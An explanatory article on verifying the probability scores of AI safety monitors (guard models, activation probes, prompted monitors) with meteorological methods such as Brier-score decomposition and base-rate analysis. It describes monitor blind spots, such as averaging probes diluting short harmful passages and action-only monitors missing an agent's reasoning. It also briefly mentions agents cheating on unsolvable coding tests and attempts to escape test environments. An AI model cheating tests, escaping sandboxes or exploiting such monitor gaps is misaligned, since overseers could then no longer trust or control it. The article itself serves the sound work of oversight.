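# Verifying the Probabilistic Judgments of AI Safety Monitors and Classifiers

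## What do AI safety monitors output, and what does verifying it mean?

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, commonly run a second AI system to watch for harm. This second system, called a monitor, reads the model's inputs, outputs or actions and scores or flags them. Some monitors look for misuse, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Others look for misbehaviour by the model itself, which matters more now that models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with access to real computer systems.

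Most monitors give each case a risk score, often a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. A score of 0.8 works as a probability of harm if about eight in ten of the cases that receive it turn out to be harmful. Checking this requires knowing which cases were harmful. Meteorologists do the same kind of check on forecasts of the chance of rain, and call it forecast verification. Few researchers have applied meteorologists' methods to AI monitors, although machine learning has its own parallel literature on classifiers.

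### Where the scores come from

A guard model is a language model trained further to label a prompt or reply as harmful or harmless. Like other language models, it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its score comes from these probabilities. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes Google's guard models, which receive a message, a written safety policy and an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No". Suppose "Yes" gets a probability of 0.60, "No" gets 0.20, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. Dropping the other tokens and rescaling gives a risk score of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, used the same rescaling to test nine guard models, because such models do not output class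 probabilities directly.

The rescaling leaves developers some choices. The full ShieldGemma formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where *LL* is the logarithm of a token's probability. Raising *T*, the temperature, or α pulls the score towards one half. The ShieldGemma team set *T* to 1 and α to 0 in its main comparison, which gives 0.75 in the example; with *T* at 2 the score would be 0.63. IBM's guard models, the subject of *Granite Guardian* (2024), first add up every variant of "yes" and of "no" among the twenty likeliest tokens. *TWGuard* (2026) skips the rescaling and takes the raw probability of the first token, or one minus it if that token is the "safe" label, which would give 0.60 here. One model reading one message can therefore yield 0.60, 0.63 or 0.75, depending on arithmetic that comes after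 the model has finished. At most one of those figures can match the real frequency of harm among such messages.

*Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on an early guard model from Meta, describes OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API as returning "probability scores" for categories such as hate or threats. But Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their tests, arguing that outsiders cannot simply read such scores as probabilities.

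A prompted monitor needs no special training. The developer gives a general-purpose language model instructions and the material to check. For an agent, that material may be a long transcript of its written reasoning, its calls to other software and its final answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Monitors at OpenAI generally see everything. Some prompted monitors don't produce a number. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents assigns a category and a severity level. Severity describes how bad the conduct would be, not how likely it is that the monitor's judgment is correct.

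Developers can also have the model write its score as text. *FlexGuard* (2026) uses a trained guard model that is instructed to give a numeric risk score and a category of harm. The model generates this score token by token, like any other text, so "80 out of 100" does not necessarily correspond to a frequency of eight in ten unless training or a later adjustment makes it do so.

Activation probes work on the inside of the model. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers for each token, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in Gemini, the company's main language model. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products,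 averages the sums over all tokens and adds a constant. The result, *z*, can be any number, and the logistic function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A *z* of 0 becomes 0.5, a *z* of 2 becomes 0.88 and a *z* of −3 becomes 0.05. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

Probes are popular because they add little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that they reuse activations the model has to compute anyway. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind matched the accuracy of prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe's score also depends on how its designers choose to combine the token scores. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which 20 harmful ones score +5 each and the rest score −1. The average is −0.88,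 which the logistic function turns into 0.29, whereas the maximum of 5 becomes 0.99. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long document, which is one reason the DeepMind team built probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

Almost all of these monitors assess text that already exists, so their scores are closer to a diagnosis than to a forecast. *ProbGuard* (2026) is an exception, because its score is the probability that an unfinished reply will end up unsafe. Its training targets are estimates of that probability, made by repeatedly sampling continuations from the same point and measuring how often they turn out unsafe.

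### From score to flag to reviewer

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a project on safety filters for Bangla-language models, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is 0.43 or more. It sends a remaining prompt for review if no label gets a probability above 0.55, and otherwise allows it. A second setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 to catch more harmful prompts, but it also refuses more harmless ones.

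The developers chose 0.43 by trying thresholds on a small development set. Flagging alone doesn't require a score of 0.43 to mean a 43% chance of harm. If someone squared every score and the threshold, the filter would refuse exactly the same prompts. A monitor can therefore flag well even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities. Their meaning matters when an overseer wants to use the scores to estimate how many of this week's flags are real, or to set a threshold by weighing the downside of needless blocks against the harm that blocking might prevent.

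A threshold set on one sample of requests can also work poorly on another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) set each probe's threshold so that about 95% of a sample of harmful requests would score above it, then applied the same threshold to pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. For one Llama model, this blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

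Developers tend to run a monitor that needs little compute on every input, and one that needs more on the inputs the first leaves in doubt. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested passes prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those whose score reaches an upper threshold, and sends those in between to a prompted language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

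Other pipelines send only the flagged cases onward. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for unauthorised internet access, a simple first scan passed 9.2 million to its Claude model for closer review. The company's routine monitoring of its own agents has a second stage that filters out false positives before researchers read the rest, according to a summary of its August 2026 Risk Report on the blog rud.is (2026). When waiting is dangerous, the monitor acts before a human reviews the case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and, when it finds one, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

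### Counting flags against the truth

Once every case is either flagged or not, and either harmful or not, four counts describe the monitor's record. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 cases, of which 50 are truly harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful (here 50 / 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (40 / 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (95 / 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (40 / 135, or about 30%).

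Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table, so a change in the mix of harmful and harmless cases does not by itself alter them. Precision depends on the mix because it uses both columns. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were harmful, a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 80 harmful and 90 harmless cases, and precision would rise to 47%. Guan and colleagues wanted to compare models that misbehave at different rates, so they multiplied recall by the share of harmless cases left unflagged, which gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 for either mix.

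The base rate depends on the collection of cases, and it varies widely between test sets. Among the benchmarks in *Granite Guardian*, 13% of the prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, are harmful. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so that set can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

Meteorology has two similar terms that are easy to confuse. The "false alarm ratio" is the share of *flags* that are wrong, or one minus precision, which is 95 / 135, or 70%, in the table above. The "false alarm rate" is the false-positive rate, which is 10% in the same table. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, calculates both for an invented year of daily rain forecasts, with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct forecasts of no rain. The ratio is 38 / 120, or 0.32, and the rate is 38 / 260, or 0.15.

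Everything in the table also depends on what counts as one case. An agent may trigger dozens of checks in a single task, but reviewers examine tasks rather than individual checks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each check on a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false flag, and a task contains ten independent checks, about 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will raise at least one false flag. A developer could therefore report the same monitor's false-positive rate as either 5% or 40%.

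The lower row of the table is harder to fill in. A team that reads only flagged cases can compute the monitor's precision, because it learns that 40 of the 135 flags were right. It cannot compute recall without knowing about the ten harmful cases the monitor missed.

### What it means to verify a probability

The meteorologists' website defines verification as comparing a forecast with what actually occurred, "or some good estimate of the true outcome". It adds that the methods suit estimates as well as forecasts, so they can be applied to monitors that assess existing text. For a yes-or-no forecast, the comparison is the two-by-two table. Probabilities have to be verified as a set, because a single case can rarely show that one was wrong. A 30% chance of rain, for example, is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The verifier gathers the cases that scored about 0.3, finds out how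 many were harmful, and repeats this at every other score level.

Verifying a monitor's output requires knowing the truth about each case, which for AI monitors is usually somebody's judgement. The ShieldGemma team sent each example to three raters and took the majority view. Granite Guardian's annotators agreed less on some kinds of harm than on others, with agreement scores ranging from 0.67 for jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safety rules) in replies to 0.89 for unethical behaviour in prompts. Professional reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic, for example, found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some flawed training environments as false positives after its monitors had flagged them. Guan and colleagues avoided relying on such judgements in some of their tests by giving agents programming problems that have no honest solution, so any agent whose code passed the checks must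 have cheated.

A verifier who has both the scores and the truth about each case can measure two separate properties, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Resolution is how much those frequencies differ between cases that received different scores. Suppose it rains on three days in ten. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. If a second forecaster says 90% before every dry day and 10% before every wet one, he is very badly calibrated but has perfect resolution, and anyone who has noticed the pattern can use his forecasts to predict rain correctly every time.

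A monitor that gave each of the 1,000 cases in the table a score of 0.05 would, like the first forecaster, be calibrated but useless for finding the 50 harmful ones. The Brier score, the standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts, reflects both calibration and resolution, but poor calibration and poor resolution need different fixes. Given enough past cases, a developer can fix poor calibration by relabelling the scores, much as the rival's listeners learn to read 90% as "dry". Relabelling cannot add resolution, because that requires the monitor to distinguish between cases it currently treats alike.

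## How do forecasters score probabilities?

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, was looking for a way to mark forecasts that forecasters could not exploit. Under the marking schemes of his day, it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed that forecasters state probabilities, and that the marker average the squared differences between those probabilities and what happened. In modern notation the Brier score is

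$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability stated for a case, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the average runs over all *N* cases. A lower average is better. For a monitor, the event is that a transcript is harmful. A harmful transcript given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one given 0.2 adds 0.64.

Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score, so scores in older papers run from 0 to 2. In his example of ten real forecasts, it rained on three occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. Stating a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, the best score any constant forecast could get (20% would have scored 0.44). Forecasters still usually use a constant forecast of the base rate as their benchmark.

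### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of harm is *q* but states *p*. She expects the case to be harmful with probability *q*, at a cost of (1 − *p*)², and harmless with probability 1 − *q*, at a cost of *p*². Her expected score is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only if the probability she states, *p*, equals the one she believes, *q*. With a belief of 0.3, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 0.3, 0.25 if she states 0.5 and 0.30 if she states 0.

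A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The average absolute difference between probability and outcome isn't proper, though it looks as reasonable as the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 would expect an absolute error of 0.42 if she stated 0.3, but only 0.30 if she stated 0. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the simple error rate, which counts the cases on the wrong side of 0.5, is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a monitor that scores a case at 0.51 the same mark as one that scores it at 0.99.

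The choice of score matters even for software, which has no motive to hedge, because developers train, tune and choose monitors by their scores. If harm is rare, a developer who picks the monitor with the lowest absolute error will tend to pick one that gives nearly everything a probability close to 0. Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that these scores do not depend on whether a person or a machine produced the probabilities.

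### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers call log loss or cross-entropy. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$-y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

This score is strictly proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in its treatment of confident errors. For a transcript that turns out to be harmful, the two scores are:

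| Stated probability of harm | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score is almost the same whether a monitor gives a harmful transcript a 0.01 or 0.001 probability of being harmful. Under the logarithmic score, each tenfold drop in that probability adds 2.3 to the penalty. A single harmful transcript given a probability of exactly 0 makes the average penalty infinite, however well the monitor did on the others. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the result then depends on the minimum they choose. The largest possible penalty for a harmful transcript is 9.2 with a minimum of 0.0001 and 13.8 with a minimum of 0.000001.

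The harsher penalty suits a monitor when nobody reviews the cases it scores low. It is a drawback if the labels are unreliable, because a few harmless transcripts mislabeled as harmful can dominate the average. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) found relatively little guidance on which strictly proper rule to use.

### Splitting the Brier score

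In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into separate terms for calibration and resolution.

Start with all the cases that received one particular score, *P*ₖ. Suppose there are *n*ₖ of them and a fraction *f*ₖ turned out to be harmful. Their average squared error follows from the same algebra as the proof above, with the observed frequency *f*ₖ in place of the belief *q*:

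$$(P_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$$

The Brier score of the whole collection is the average of this over all the groups, weighted by their size:

$$BS = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}f_k(1-f_k)$$

Yates (1982) says in *External Correspondence* that Frederick Sanders was apparently the first to publish this two-part version, in 1963. The sum that contains *P*ₖ is the miscalibration. The other sum measures how mixed the groups are and is zero if every group is entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

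Some of that mixing comes from the collection and not from the monitor. Call the base rate *b*. It is the weighted average of the *f*ₖ, so the weighted average of (*f*ₖ − *b*)² equals the weighted average of *f*ₖ² minus *b*². This allows the mixing to be rewritten:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}f_k(1-f_k) = b - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}f_k^2 = b(1-b) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-b)^2$$

Putting this back into the Brier score gives Murphy's decomposition:

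$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Resolution is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. Meteorologists usually call the miscalibration term "reliability", although a larger value means the forecasts are less reliable.

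Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* also derives the same three numbers, with hardly any algebra. It scores three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes: the originals, a recalibrated set that replaces each *P*ₖ with the observed frequency *f*ₖ, and the constant base rate. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate, and uncertainty is the base rate's own score.

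### Two monitors on 10,000 transcripts

Here is an invented example. Of 10,000 transcripts, 100 are harmful. Monitor A gives every transcript a score of 0.01. Monitor B gives 0.9 to 200 transcripts, of which 80 are harmful, and 0.01 to the other 9,800, of which 20 are harmful. Their Brier scores are

$$BS_A = \frac{100 \times 0.99^2 + 9{,}900 \times 0.01^2}{10{,}000} = 0.0099$$

$$BS_B = \frac{80 \times 0.1^2 + 120 \times 0.9^2 + 20 \times 0.99^2 + 9{,}780 \times 0.01^2}{10{,}000} = 0.0119$$

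Monitor B has the worse score, even though it picks out 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts and Monitor A picks out none. The 120 harmless transcripts to which Monitor B gave a probability of 0.9 account for 82% of its total.

The decomposition shows what went wrong. Monitor A has one group, with a stated probability of 0.01 and an observed frequency of 0.01, so its miscalibration and its resolution are both zero. In Monitor B's high group the observed frequency is 80 / 200, or 0.4. In its low group it is 20 / 9,800, or about 0.002. Hence

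$$\text{miscalibration} = 0.02\,(0.9-0.4)^2 + 0.98\,(0.01-0.002)^2 = 0.0051$$

$$\text{resolution} = 0.02\,(0.4-0.01)^2 + 0.98\,(0.002-0.01)^2 = 0.0031$$

Recalibrating Monitor B means replacing 0.9 with 0.4 and 0.01 with 0.002. This removes the miscalibration and leaves the resolution as it was:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0051 | 0 |
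| Resolution | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0119 | 0.0068 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | −0.20 | 0.31 |

The Brier skill score in the last row is the proportional improvement over a reference forecast, here the constant base rate:

$$BSS = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{reference}}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, the reference forecast has a score of 0, and any forecast worse than the reference has a negative score. After recalibration, Monitor B's error is about 31% lower than that of a forecast that always gives the base rate.

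### Comparing scores from different collections

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across collections because the uncertainty term differs. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who assess different pools of patients. The first has the better score, 0.13 against 0.23, but only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.09 in the first pool and about 0.25 in the second, so the first diagnostician did worse than the base rate and the second did slightly better.

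A model that states every risk exactly can get a worse Brier score than an inaccurate model tested on a more predictable population. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated patients whose true risks were known. When those risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact model had a median Brier score of 0.167. In a simulated population with more predictable outcomes, a model that overstated every risk by 0.1 scored 0.064. Hoessly concludes that Brier scores are only worth comparing within the same population and context.

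One way around this is to average the squared errors on harmful and harmless cases separately. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that these two averages do not change with the mix of cases, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. On harmful transcripts, the average is 0.98 for Monitor A and 0.20 for Monitor B before recalibration. On harmless transcripts, it is 0.0001 for Monitor A and 0.0099 for Monitor B. The two averages work much like recall and the false-positive rate, and Monitor B's advantage is visible in them but not in the overall Brier score.

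A skill score adjusts for the base rate, but it can still make a monitor look better than it is if the reference forecast is too weak. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures, made up to three months ahead, with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. The resolution fell because Europe was warming and the previous summer's temperature already contained much of the information in the forecasts.

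A monitor could similarly give 0.05 to every prompt about computer security and 0.001 to every other prompt. If those are the true frequencies, the monitor is calibrated and has some resolution, but it cannot separate an attacker from a security researcher. Each topic's base rate would be a fairer reference than the overall base rate. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) makes the related point that Murphy's terms assume all the forecasts concern the same kind of event, and that an overall base rate means little in tournaments that mix questions on elections, disease and war.

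### What recalibration can repair

Monitor B improved because its scores already separated two groups with very different frequencies of harm. Monitor A puts every case in one group, so relabelling cannot give it any resolution.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes this as a loss of information between the input and the score. In its example, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, and a classifier gives them all 0.5. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from the lost information and 0.09 from uncertainty that remains even if one knows which half a case belongs to. Recalibration cannot reduce either part, since that would take a different classifier for the 0.16 and better inputs for the 0.09.

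Monitors can lack information because their input is incomplete or because they lose it when computing a score. A probe that averages its token scores may give a long document with one harmful passage the same score as a document that is mildly suspicious throughout, and recalibration cannot separate the two. A monitor that sees only an agent's actions misses any evidence of bad intent in the agent's written reasoning.

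Recalibration changes little if the developer uses the scores only to flag transcripts, because the developer can adjust the threshold to match the new scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the original Monitor B flags 200 transcripts and the recalibrated version flags none. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the recalibrated version flags the same 200.

The table above makes recalibration look better than it is, because it uses the same transcripts to find the new scores and to test them. The developer should learn the relabelling from one set of cases and test it on another. Small samples also distort the estimates of miscalibration and resolution.

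A developer can lose calibration again by combining monitors. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as Monitor B but makes its mistakes independently, and the developer recalibrates both and averages their scores. About 64 of the 100 harmful transcripts would be flagged by both monitors, but only one or two of the 9,900 harmless ones. These transcripts would have an average score of 0.4, even though about 98% of them would be harmful. Real monitors tend to share some of their mistakes, which would lower that percentage. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that averaging calibrated classifiers does not generally give a calibrated result, so the developer has to check the calibration of the combined score.

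### The same split for other scores

The logarithmic score reverses the ranking of the two monitors, with 0.0475 for the original Monitor B and 0.0560 for Monitor A. The Brier penalty for a false alarm at 0.9 is 0.81, nearly as large as the 0.98 for a harmful transcript given 0.01. The logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, so the 80 harmful transcripts that Monitor B catches outweigh its 120 false alarms. If Monitor B had given its high group 0.99 instead of 0.9, its logarithmic score would have risen to 0.0744, much worse than Monitor A's, while its Brier score would have risen only from 0.0119 to 0.0138.

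Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. Each has its own measure of the distance between two probabilities, which for the Brier score is the squared difference. For Monitor B, the logarithmic version is

$$0.0475 = \underbrace{0.0197}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{0.0282}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.0560}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

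This time resolution outweighs miscalibration. Bröcker shows that theory alone can't determine how a score will rank two miscalibrated forecasts, even if one contains all the information in the other. Monitor B contains all the information in Monitor A, whose forecast is constant, but the two scores rank them differently. Once both are calibrated, Monitor B does better under every strictly proper score. Developers choosing a monitor to build on should therefore compare candidates after recalibration, while those who have to use a monitor's outputs as they are should compare them before it.

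### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram shows both calibration and resolution. It plots observed frequency against stated probability, so the points for a calibrated forecaster lie on the diagonal. Brier published the same information as a table for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had stated 80% or more, it rained half the time, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

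Monitor A has a single point on the diagonal, at 0.01. Monitor B has one point near the origin and another far below the diagonal, at a stated probability of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 0.4. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high. A flat line means the observed frequency hardly changes with the score, so the scores have little resolution.

The diagram can also show whether a group of cases raises or lowers the skill score. A group raises it if the group's point is vertically closer to the diagonal than to a horizontal line at the base rate. The point for Monitor B's high group is 0.50 from the diagonal and 0.39 from the base-rate line, so the group lowers the skill score to below zero.

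Most diagrams include a histogram of how often each probability was used, which shows sharpness. Sharp forecasts are close to 0 or 1 instead of clustering around the base rate. *Forecast verification* stresses that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so a forecaster can be sharp and wrong. Monitor B became less sharp when its 0.9 changed to 0.4, but its Brier score improved. Monitor A's 0.01 is close to 0, but it is also the base rate, so Monitor A has no sharpness.

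Real monitors rarely produce just two values. If nearly every transcript has its own score, nearly every group contains only one case, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Verifiers therefore sort the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat each bin as a group. Expected calibration error, a common measure in machine learning, also uses bins.

The results can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different diagrams. Siegert explains that when binning replaces each forecast with its bin's average, the decomposition describes a new, coarser set of forecasts, whose Brier score generally differs from that of the original set.

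Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the full Brier score also includes the variance of the scores within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. In 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, leaving out these terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. For Monitor B, leaving them out understates the Brier score. With all 10,000 transcripts in one bin, the average score is 0.0278 and the observed frequency is 0.01. Using a single bin hides nearly all of the miscalibration, which appears to be only 0.0003. Resolution is zero, and the three terms add up to 0.0102 instead of 0.0119.

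Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend using the data to set the bins. Their method sorts the cases by forecast probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises. For example, if equally large groups with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 have observed frequencies of 0.30 and 0.20, the method merges them into one group with a frequency of 0.25. Merging continues until the frequencies no longer fall anywhere, and the resulting frequencies become the recalibrated forecasts. Two analysts with the same data will get the same diagram, and miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty combine to give exactly the original score.

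The method assumes that risk never falls as the score rises. For the forecaster who says 90% before every dry day and 10% before every wet one, it would merge all the forecasts into one group and give a resolution of zero. A developer who suspects that a monitor gives its highest scores to a harmless kind of text should therefore look at the raw frequencies too.

### A decomposition without bins

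Yates proposed a split that needs no groups at all:

$$BS = b(1-b) + \mathrm{Var}(p) + (\bar{p}-b)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,y)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average score, Var(*p*) is the variance of the scores and Cov(*p*, *y*) is their covariance with the outcomes. It is what the formula of Stephenson and colleagues becomes when all the cases are in one bin. For the original Monitor B,

$$0.0119 = 0.0099 + 0.0155 + 0.0003 - 0.0139$$

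The squared bias, $(\bar{p}-b)^2$, compares the average score with the base rate. An overseer who added up Monitor B's scores to estimate the number of harmful transcripts would get 278 instead of 100, but the squared bias looks negligible here because squaring shrinks small numbers.

Yates considered the covariance central to forecasting skill because it measures how much the scores move with the outcomes. Monitor B's average score is 0.72 on harmful transcripts and 0.02 on harmless ones. If every transcript received its group's average score, the variance of the scores would be 0.0049. The other 0.0107 of Monitor B's variance comes from differences within each group, which don't help distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Yates calls this part excess.

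A forecaster can't just aim for low variance, because the variance is zero only if it states the same probability every time. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) therefore regroups the terms into three penalties, none of which can be negative. The first penalizes scores that vary more or less than the outcomes, the second penalizes imperfect correlation with the outcomes, and the third penalizes bias. All three are zero only if every score is 0 or 1 and correct. Otherwise, a single penalty can mislead when read alone. Recalibrating Monitor B lowers its penalty for imperfect correlation from 0.0109 to 0.0049 but raises its penalty for mismatched variance from 0.0006 to 0.0019, because calibrated scores of 0.4 and 0.002 vary much less than outcomes of 1 and 0.

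## What changes when harm is rare?

In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. His results from March to May were:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
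| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after he published them, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces many of the scores that forecasters still use to the argument that followed.

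Finley did have skill. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of his cases, but in 28% of the cases where he forecast one. Ebert and Milne (2022) calculate in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that he scored about 15 times as many hits as 100 random tornado forecasts would have. Accuracy doesn't show this because his 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado far outnumber all the other cases.

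### How many flags are real

The harms that AI monitors look for may be much rarer than tornadoes. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one case in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million cases, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

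On a test set of 500,000 harmful and 500,000 harmless cases, the same monitor would flag 450,000 of the harmful cases and 5,000 of the harmless ones, a precision of 98.9%.

Bayes' rule gives the precision at any base rate. With *H* for recall, *F* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, a share *Hb* of all cases is both harmful and flagged, and a share *F*(1 − *b*) is harmless and flagged. Therefore

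$$\text{precision} = \frac{Hb}{Hb + F(1-b)}$$

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{H}{F}$$

A flag from this monitor multiplies the odds of harm by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. Even odds become 90 to 1, a near certainty, but odds of 1 to 9,999 become only about 1 to 111.

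Catching all 100 harmful cases would raise the monitor's precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, whereas cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.3%. For half its flags to be correct, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless case in 11,000. A test on a few thousand harmless cases is too small to measure a rate that low.

A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, checks only the cases the first one flagged, and errs independently. It would keep 81 of the 90 harmful cases and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, for a precision of 45%, or lower if the two monitors share some mistakes.

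A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The 10,089 flagged cases include 90 harmful ones, whereas the same number of cases chosen at random would contain about one on average. Among the unflagged cases, about one in 99,000 is harmful. But a reviewer who expects 99% of flags to be real, as they were on the test set, will greatly overestimate the chance that any given flag is real. Accuracy would be misleading here, as it was in 1884, because the monitor is right about 99.0% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

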